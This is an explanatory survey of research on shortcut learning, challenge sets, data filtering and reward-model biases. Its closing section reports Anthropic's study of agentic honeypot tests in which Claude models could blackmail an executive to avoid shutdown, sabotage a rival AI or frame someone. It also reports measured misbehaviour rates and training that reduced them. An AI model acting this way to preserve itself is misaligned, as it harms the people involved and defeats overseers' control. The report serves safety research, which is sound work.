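The results of the early rounds match those of the randomised trial, which had only one round and a fixed model. A small adversarial set covers a few weaknesses in depth and leaves out much of the task. With more rounds and an improving model, the writers have to find other weaknesses, and the collection gradually covers more of the task. The sentences written against the updated model contained more distinct words and word pairs than the others, and their grammar became more complex from round to round.

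The examples chosen because models fail on them also contained weaker shortcuts than ordinary examples. A model that saw only the second sentence labeled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of ordinary examples. When nearly all of that sentence's words appeared in the passage, the answer was yes 47.3% of the time, compared with 54.2% in ordinary examples.

But coverage may have mattered so much because there were only ten passages. Each method supplied about 700 verified examples per passage, and people writing without a model may run out of obvious questions to ask about one passage. The trial's training sets had between three and four questions per passage, so its ordinary writers never reached that point. For a developer who can keep adding new passages, the benefit of ordinary data might therefore take much longer to level off, if it ever does.

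The study also gives no evidence that the models relied less on shortcuts beyond these ten passages. Wallace and colleagues tested the three final models on HANS and MNLI, and all scored about the same as the model they had started from. The evidence so far shows only that the models got better at handling what people can ask about the ten passages. A larger collection might do better, since about 7,000 examples are few compared with the more than 900,000 inference pairs the starting model had already learned from.

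### Filtering out the easy examples

Researchers can also look for difficult examples in data they already have. This is much cheaper than paying people to write new ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite, which removes examples that are too easy to predict. For SNLI, the researchers trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and used it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. AFLite then repeats three steps:

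1. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
2. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the examples with the highest shares, as long as they exceed a set threshold.

The filtering stops when too few examples exceed the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size. The reasoning is that a simple classifier can reliably predict an example's label only if some simple pattern gives it away, so such examples can be removed without anyone having to identify the pattern.

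AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, RoBERTa averaged 59.6% after training on the filtered pairs, 46.1% after training on all of SNLI and 30.0% after training on a random 182,000 pairs. The test left out the HANS pairs where the answer is yes, so part of the gain could have come from answering no too often, as it did for BERT in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. On seven other groups of test examples, training on the filtered pairs gave scores between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than training on all of SNLI.

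Filtering also makes a test harder. With a stricter threshold that left 92,000 training pairs, RoBERTa scored 62.6% when trained and tested on filtered data, compared with 92.6% on the original SNLI. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% on the original test when trained on 92,000 random pairs. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, about a third of RoBERTa's drop, so the filter had kept a larger share of examples that are hard or badly labelled.

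Discarding training images can hurt a model more than choosing the remaining ones carefully helps it. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested a model on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on the same number of random ones, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

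Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted examples by how a model learns them. After each pass through the training data, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They then calculated two numbers for each example:

confidence = average of these probabilities

variability = standard deviation of these probabilities

An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.29, which makes it "ambiguous". One that stays near 0.95 is "easy to learn", and one that stays near 0.05 is "hard to learn". (*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* used this kind of ambiguity to choose its challenge examples.)

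The researchers then trained new RoBERTa models on a third of each dataset. The table shows accuracy on three tasks. In QNLI, which comes from SQuAD, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two names or nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The second column for each task shows accuracy on an out-of-distribution test.

| Training data | SNLI | Diagnostic inference pairs | QNLI | Jia and Liang's misleading sentences | WinoGrande | Older gap-filling test |
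|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 61.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 93.8% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models trained on the most ambiguous third of the dataset scored 1.6 to 2.2 points higher on every out-of-distribution test than models trained on all of it, and lost at most 1 point in-distribution. The gains are modest, and the two SNLI columns show the best of three runs instead of the average. Still, difficult examples made good training data here, unlike in the randomised trial.

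The amount and mixture of the data may explain the difference. A third of SNLI is more than 180,000 pairs, about 16 times the size of the trial's training sets. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or roughly 7,000 examples, the model did no better than guessing, although a random 17% was enough for it to learn. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this. Ambiguous examples, unlike the questions that had fooled BERT, are also ones the model sometimes gets right.

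The examples that a model never learns are a worse choice, because many have wrong labels. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize mislabelled examples by the model's low confidence in their labels, then checked a sample by hand. In the SNLI sample, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the rest.

Counterexamples to a shortcut also turn up in the hard-to-learn region, alongside mislabeled examples. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained a deliberately weak model on MNLI to find examples where simple patterns mislead, and the examples that this model got wrong with high certainty fell in that region. Difficulty alone therefore cannot separate the most useful corrective examples from the mislabeled ones.

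### Keeping counterexamples for the test

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) object to filtered benchmarks. They argue that filtering never removes every shortcut and that the subtle ones that remain are harder to notice and study. They propose instead to evaluate models by training them on the examples that fit the shortcuts and testing them on the ones that don't. A model can then do well only if its training method makes it learn more than the shortcuts.

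The counterexamples are found automatically in three ways. The first uses examples that dataset cartography identifies as hard to learn. The second uses examples that a model gets wrong when it sees only part of the input, such as the second sentence. The third sorts examples into ten groups according to how similarly a model represents them. If most sentence pairs in a group are contradictions, the pairs with other labels count as counterexamples.

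The table shows what happened when they used the third method to remove counterexamples from MNLI, about 21% of its training pairs, and trained RoBERTa-Large on the rest. (The 88.4% is an average over all three methods.)

| Training data | Ordinary MNLI test | Counterexamples in the MNLI test | HANS pairs where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| A random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
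| MNLI without the counterexamples | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

The natural counterexamples in ordinary training data were enough for RoBERTa to resist the overlap shortcut on HANS about half the time. Without them it almost never did, though its score on the ordinary test barely changed. This supports the idea behind filtering, that a minority of training examples accounts for much of a model's resistance to shortcuts.

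Filtering can only select from examples already in the dataset. Training on the most ambiguous third of the reduced MNLI set raised accuracy on the counterexamples only from 50.5% to 51.4%. Restoring some of the missing counterexamples worked much better. Across the four datasets studied, putting back 20% of them, which for MNLI is about 4% of the original training set, closed about half of the gap. Further additions helped less, and even restoring 70% did not close the gap completely.

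The same kind of example can be useful for both training and testing, but its value as a test depends on what the model has already seen. A developer who wants the most robust model should train on these counterexamples, while a researcher comparing training methods has a reason to withhold them. Reif and Schwartz stress that they do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose. Their tests probably contain some labelling errors, especially those made from hard-to-learn examples. RoBERTa scored 14.8% on that version of the ANLI test, even after training on all of ANLI.

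### Pruning in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested filtering methods on datasets with known shortcuts. Developers often prune training data to save computing time, and many methods keep the most difficult examples. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five measures of difficulty on ten image and text datasets.

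The first test was whether each measure gives higher scores to counterexamples, such as water birds on land, than to other examples. Average precision shows how well a ranking puts the counterexamples near the top. A measure that counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it had an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order. Measures of how far an example lies from other examples did little better than chance on more realistic data. On pictures of cars with misleading objects nearby, one of them scored 5.2%, against 5.0% for a random order.

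Choosing difficult examples could weaken the shortcut in the selected data, but it did not reliably make models more robust. Small training sets were a particular problem. As Waterbirds shrank through random removal of examples, average accuracy stayed high while accuracy in the worst group fell considerably, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the decline. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found in *DROP* (a pruning method, unrelated to the question-answering dataset) that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

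In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) reduced reliance on shortcuts by removing a small part of the training data. Their method also outperformed earlier ones when the shortcut was easy to identify. Their university, NC State (2025), reports no significant adverse effects.

Training on hard examples may reduce another kind of robustness, the ability to withstand tiny input changes calculated to fool a model. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), leaving hard examples out of training made models more robust to such changes but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The paper attributes this to models memorizing hard examples instead of learning general features from them. Training on inputs with these calculated changes can also make models less robust when the relation between a shortcut and the label changes, an earlier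 finding that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on.

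## Studies that measure several shortcuts at once

A model that stops using one shortcut may start using the intended feature or another shortcut. Researchers who measure only the first shortcut can wrongly conclude that the model no longer relies on shortcuts. If the second shortcut still works on the challenge set, accuracy there rises in either case. The linear model of learning predicts a switch to the second shortcut when corrective data balances only the first.

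### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, an image dataset with two known shortcuts: the background and an object beside the vehicle. A model must tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a vehicle pasted onto a background with another object next to it. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country vehicles usually appear on forest or field roads next to animals such as cows. The two cues are independent, so both match the vehicle in about 90% of the training images and neither does in 0.25%.

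ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 97.6% of images correctly when they had the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training data. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. With both misleading, it got about 28% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When only one cue is misleading, the other usually still leads the network to the right answer, so a test that changes only the background greatly understates the network's dependence on shortcuts.

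Li and colleagues then tried four correction methods that need labels showing which cue value each image has. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. DI trains a separate output for each value of the cue, and SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size. The fourth is DFR, the best method on Waterbirds. With labels for just one cue, every method increased the fall in accuracy that occurs when only the other cue misleads.

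A wider gap may not mean that the network uses the other cue more. Before correction, a helpful background made up for many misleading objects. Once the network ignores backgrounds, it gets those images wrong even if objects affect it as much as before. The "average effect" columns below allow for this. They show the difference in accuracy between images where the uncorrected cue fits and images where it misleads, averaged over the cases where the corrected cue fits and where it misleads. This calculation is not in the paper but uses its published accuracies. All figures are in percentage points.

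| Method | Background corrected: object gap | Background corrected: average effect of object | Object corrected: background gap | Object corrected: average effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 33.4 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| GroupDRO | 26.9 | 40.5 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DI | 27.0 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 37.7 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 38.5 |

On this measure, one shortcut clearly replaced another in one case, when SUBG balanced the objects and the average effect of the background rose from 37.4 to 64.2 points. GroupDRO raised the effect of the other cue by 6 to 7 points, and in the remaining five cases that effect changed by between −5.5 and +4.3 points. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose in all eight cases, although balancing the objects with SUBG raised it only from 28.8% to 30.7%. Correcting one shortcut therefore helped, but less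 than a test of that shortcut alone would suggest.

SUBG balances a dataset by discarding examples. Balancing one cue leaves a tenth of the images, and the other cue still matches the class in 95% of those. With labels for both cues, SUBG reduced the accuracy gap for each cue to less than 5 points, but making the groups equal left only 1% of the images, and accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training set fell to 71.1%. Balancing each additional shortcut would shrink the data further.

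Methods that look for counterexamples automatically had a related problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. When the first network trained for one pass through the data, JTT narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, it narrowed the object gap to 5.3 but widened the background gap to 23.3. The first network learns to use the background slightly before the object, so its early errors reveal mostly one shortcut. Filtering methods that select examples by a weak model's mistakes could miss other shortcuts for the same reason.

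### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in its validation set do. To test whether models rely on the watermark, they laid a transparent one over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested.

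Mistaking other things for cartons probably explains less than a third of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop, since the probability it gave to "carton" rose by an average of only 7.6 points. The overlay may cause the rest by disturbing the picture. The real cartons provide better evidence of the shortcut. ResNet-50 recognized them 40 points more often with the watermark than without it, and versions of CLIP gained 12 to 16 points.

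The researchers next retrained ResNet-50's final layer on edited images. Some edits added watermarks at random, others changed the texture, and others replaced the background. For each shortcut, the table shows how much accuracy drops on a test that disrupts that shortcut. The carton column shows how much accuracy on real cartons rises when they have a watermark. Smaller numbers are better throughout.

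| Training images | Watermark loss | Carton gain | Texture loss | Background loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark edits | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture edits | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background edits | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one final layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each kind of edit helped most with its own shortcut. Li and colleagues count the increases on other shortcuts as amplification, but these are small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points corresponds to three images. The ImageNet evidence that narrow corrections leave other shortcuts in place is clearer than the evidence that they strengthen those shortcuts.

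Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains one final layer for each kind of edit and another for unedited images. A separate classifier predicts which kind of change a new image has and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this cut the loss in accuracy to 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were, with 96.7% accuracy on the training mix. Much of the benefit on ImageNet's watermark came from the data alone, since a single final layer trained on all three edits also improved every reported measure. The method still requires someone to identify each shortcut and write an edit for it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that a complete set of such edits would make a model robust to any change in the shortcuts, while mitigating only one can increase reliance on another.

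### What debiased language models learn instead

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, asked why debiasing methods score higher on challenge sets. They created six tasks, each with two planted shortcuts, and corrected BERT for one (the known shortcut) but not the other (the hidden shortcut). In one task, a model decides whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" implies the same sentence with "illness". The known shortcut was the verb, with "hate" replaced by "like" when the answer was yes and by "love" when it was no. The hidden shortcut was whether both sentences began with the same phrase, such as "What we think".

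The table shows how often BERT's answer agreed with each shortcut before and after the researchers reweighted the training examples against the known shortcut. Since the shortcuts are unrelated to the right answer in this test, a model that ignores them would agree with each about half the time. The last column shows accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Agreement with known shortcut | Agreement with hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
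|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Common sense | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

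All six corrections were successful when measured only by the known shortcut, but on three tasks BERT switched almost entirely to the hidden shortcut and improved by no more than a point on any of them. As with UrbanCars, some of the increased reliance on the hidden shortcut may have occurred because a competing cue was gone. But on the common-sense and divisibility tasks, BERT had never learned the intended feature, so the hidden shortcut was the only useful pattern left.

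Whether a model switched to the hidden shortcut depended on the method. A product-of-experts model, which learns what a shortcut-only model can't explain, also switched. Confidence regularization, which makes a model less certain on examples that can be solved with the shortcut, increased agreement with the hidden shortcut on three tasks and reduced it on the other three. It also left more reliance on the known shortcut in several tasks.

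Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment without the hidden shortcut. Reweighting then raised accuracy on the number comparison from 86.7% to 95.5%, but it lowered accuracy on three tasks and left the two hardest near 50%. The tasks are artificial, and real datasets have many more shortcuts that are harder to separate, so the experiment is stronger evidence that replacement can happen than of how often it does.

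### Why shortcuts in a reward model spread

Replacement is a particular concern for reward models, which developers use to train other language models. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

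A shortcut causes errors in an ordinary classifier, but in a reward model it also changes the inputs, because the language model learns to write answers that exploit the shortcut. Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time in public preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong correlation between length and score.

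Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They also found that the reward models were biased towards the style of particular models and by the order of the answers.

### Edited answers that expose five biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used edited answers both to test reward models and to train them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add it, for example by opening with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

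For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the human majority. Across the four reward models tested, the rate averaged 39.4% before any corrective training and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon.

For training, they took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the losing answer. A reward model that favored jargon, for example, would get these pairs wrong. They also mixed in ordinary preference pairs. After fine-tuning, miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training against several features together also reduced miscalibration for all three, so correcting one did not have to worsen the others.

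But miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, the list-formatting feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and structured answers about as often, so pushing them away from these features increased their disagreement with people. The increases are also small, about four or five of the 100 pairs for an average reward model.

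The overcorrection follows from the training pairs, in which the added feature always appears in the losing answer. A reward model can learn to penalize lists even where a list is the better format, much as caption models trained without hard positives learned to penalize edits. For sycophancy, though, greater disagreement with people may not be a fault, because the measure counts the majority's choice as correct and people sometimes prefer flattery to a more useful answer.

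### Tied pairs that teach indifference

A reward model should often ignore a feature rather than penalize it. Training can teach this with tied pairs, which are two equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant respect. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains why this works for DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Shortcuts affect training because they predict the winner themselves or because they correlate with features that do. Adding more ordinary pairs doesn't remove the problem, because they have the same correlations. When two answers have identical intended features and are equally likely to be labelled the winner, the shortcut doesn't help predict the label.

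Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a method called Crome that creates ties without a list of shortcuts. A language model first identifies what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then improves or worsens an answer in one of these respects, which gives a pair with a known winner. To create a tie, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. One may be longer or better formatted, but neither answers the new question. With d as the difference between their scores, the training loss on a tie is:

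loss = −½ × [log(1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)) + log(1 ÷ (1 + e^d))]

This is smallest when d = 0, so training pushes the two scores together.

In one setting, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% on RewardBench after ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 tests in reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. These changes were not in its training data. All the versions trained with ties did better than one trained only on pairs with a winner.

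A model can be more accurate on reworded inputs because it is better at the task overall. In an experiment where a smaller language model wrote the edits, the relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench, calculated from the published averages, was 25.6% with ordinary training, 21.6% with RRM and 20.3% with Crome. Crome therefore reduced sensitivity to irrelevant changes, but RRM achieved most of the same reduction.

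A reward model trained with the unrelated questions could learn to score two off-topic answers equally and still favor the longer one when both are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie that prevents this. They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. This version did best on reWordBench, although the one with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Such rewrites are harder to get right because changing the content often changes the style too.

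### When correcting length changes something else

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens to a language model after someone corrects its reward model. A common correction estimates how much the reward depends on length in a fixed collection of answers, and subtracts that amount:

corrected reward = reward − g × length

Here g is the estimated effect of length with the other measured features held fixed. On that collection, the correction removes the linear effect of length by construction and leaves the measured effects of the other features unchanged. But the language model then trains against the new reward and writes different answers, in which the features may be related differently.

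A simple case from their proof shows the mechanism. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The correction removes length. If the features have a normal distribution with variance 1 in the original language model's answers, then after training:

change in average confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) ÷ β

change in average quality = −(correlation of length and quality) ÷ β

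These changes are relative to a model trained on the uncorrected reward. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If longer answers contain more hedging, length and confidence are negatively correlated, so removing the reward for length makes the model sound more confident. If longer answers are also better, removing that reward lowers quality.

The fixed collection may have neither correlation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on it alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. In their construction, the reward model, the correction and the collection stay the same and only the language model differs, yet the outcome ranges from a clean improvement to a loss of quality. Measuring the features and true quality of the trained models' own answers is enough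 to distinguish these outcomes.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and penalized every token (a word or part of a word). The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
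| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

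The experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may be less accurate simply because the model has less room to work out the answer. Sycophancy did not change significantly, although the researchers found that it was linked to length in another set of 14,375 answers. Eight models wrote those answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. A correlation between two features therefore makes substitution possible but does not guarantee it.

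Changes to the training data can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that some leading reward models now favor shorter answers, even when a long mathematical solution is right and a short one is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues trace this to the developers' efforts to remove length bias from their preference data. Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model from one of those developers in their experiment, so the penalty may have been correcting a preference for length that was already weak or even reversed.

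Fein and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models, using each to pick the best of several answers. Across all questions together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The overall average hid this bias, which matters whenever a reward model chooses between answers to one question. Their own correction did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

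Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the answers a model produced or selected, but did not measure the effect on the other shortcuts. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the quality of such answers. These tests could not have detected substitution, but that does not mean most corrections fail.

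### Using a benchmark to reweight the training data

The results of Wang, Donoway and Murfet partly support the opposite conclusion. They used a diagnostic benchmark, RM-Bench, to weight the existing training pairs, without adding its examples to the training data. Each right and wrong answer in RM-Bench appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs.

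The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change its errors on the three groups. From these estimates, they calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and trained a new model with them. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs. In a finer version, they set separate targets for five subject areas.

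| Test | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the relative drop in accuracy from Easy to Hard pairs shrank from 52% to 23%, while accuracy on Normal pairs changed little. This is consistent with the model relying less on style without getting better at judging content. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the benchmark captured useful differences among the pairs beyond length. The weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points on a larger one, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

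The researchers used RM-Bench both to guide the training and to measure its success, which favors the method. Scores fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. They did not train a language model with the new reward models. The results therefore show that the reward models rely less on length and formatting when scoring RM-Bench's answers, but can't rule out the shift to confidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

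RM-Bench reports subject areas separately, which revealed a side effect. Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. These pairs teach the model not to refuse harmless requests, but because they also reward length, the method had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall.

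Restoring normal weights to these pairs reduced the loss from 44.1 to 13.3 points and kept the whole gain on Hard pairs. The version with fifteen targets reduced the loss to 1.7 points without manual repair, but gained less on Hard pairs and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

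## Training a production language model on its own safety tests

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to guide a reward model's training and to judge the result. A company that tests its language models for dangerous behavior can end up doing the same, because the obvious way to fix a fault that a test exposes is to train the model on examples like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this.

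The tests treat a model as an agent that can use software tools on its own. In one test, the model handles email for a fictional company. The messages reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down and that he is having an affair, so the model could protect itself by threatening to expose him. Two later tests give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such artificial scenarios honeypots. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on that model's testing before release, notes that the company has never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

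Blackmail is a much broader failure than reliance on one feature. No single cue predicts the right answer in training and then misleads the model in the test, so this case is only an analogy for shortcut learning. As with challenge sets, though, training on examples like those in a test may correct the model's behavior on that test and leave the fault in place elsewhere.

### Training on near-copies of the tests

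Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure, in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of responses. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the blackmail test, so the model could not have learned about the test from the web.

The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent declined to do anything unethical. The situations were all much like those in the tests, yet training on the transcripts reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

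The researchers next changed how the agent explained its choice. When generating the responses, they added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation. The best instructions were to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. The agent still declined, but it now reasoned about its values instead of just passing over the opportunity. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained on these responses, which reduced misbehavior to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

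In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the head of computer security for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. The model discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. The chats contain no blackmail and no threat to the model, and they achieved the same result with a small fraction of the data.

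| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehavior, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, agent declines | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, agent declines and reasons about values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

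Changing the scenario was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing the advice chats, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. This control shows that training on such chats does little unless the responses are good.

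Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good reasoning from the effect of good writing. Some of the comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples is not the explanation.

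The researchers also used an automated assessment that covers many kinds of misbehavior besides those in the three tests. One model invents situations and plays the other parts while a second model responds. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehavior in this assessment, and the model trained on advice scored better than the models trained on either amount of near-copies. Researchers can test a corrected model at four distances, and of these, near-copies helped with new examples of the same fault but not with held-out faults.

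### Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the three tests. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action on only two of about 52,000 prompts from the tests, or 0.004%.

Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5, released later, on such scenarios. According to its system card, Anthropic instead trained it on requests from users for whom unethical behavior would be a convenient solution. Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from the near-copies, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model.

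That is what we would expect if the near-copies had taught Sonnet 4.5 something narrow, but the comparison cannot isolate their effect because the two models belong to different classes. Anthropic also changed other training data, the reinforcement learning tasks and the rewards.

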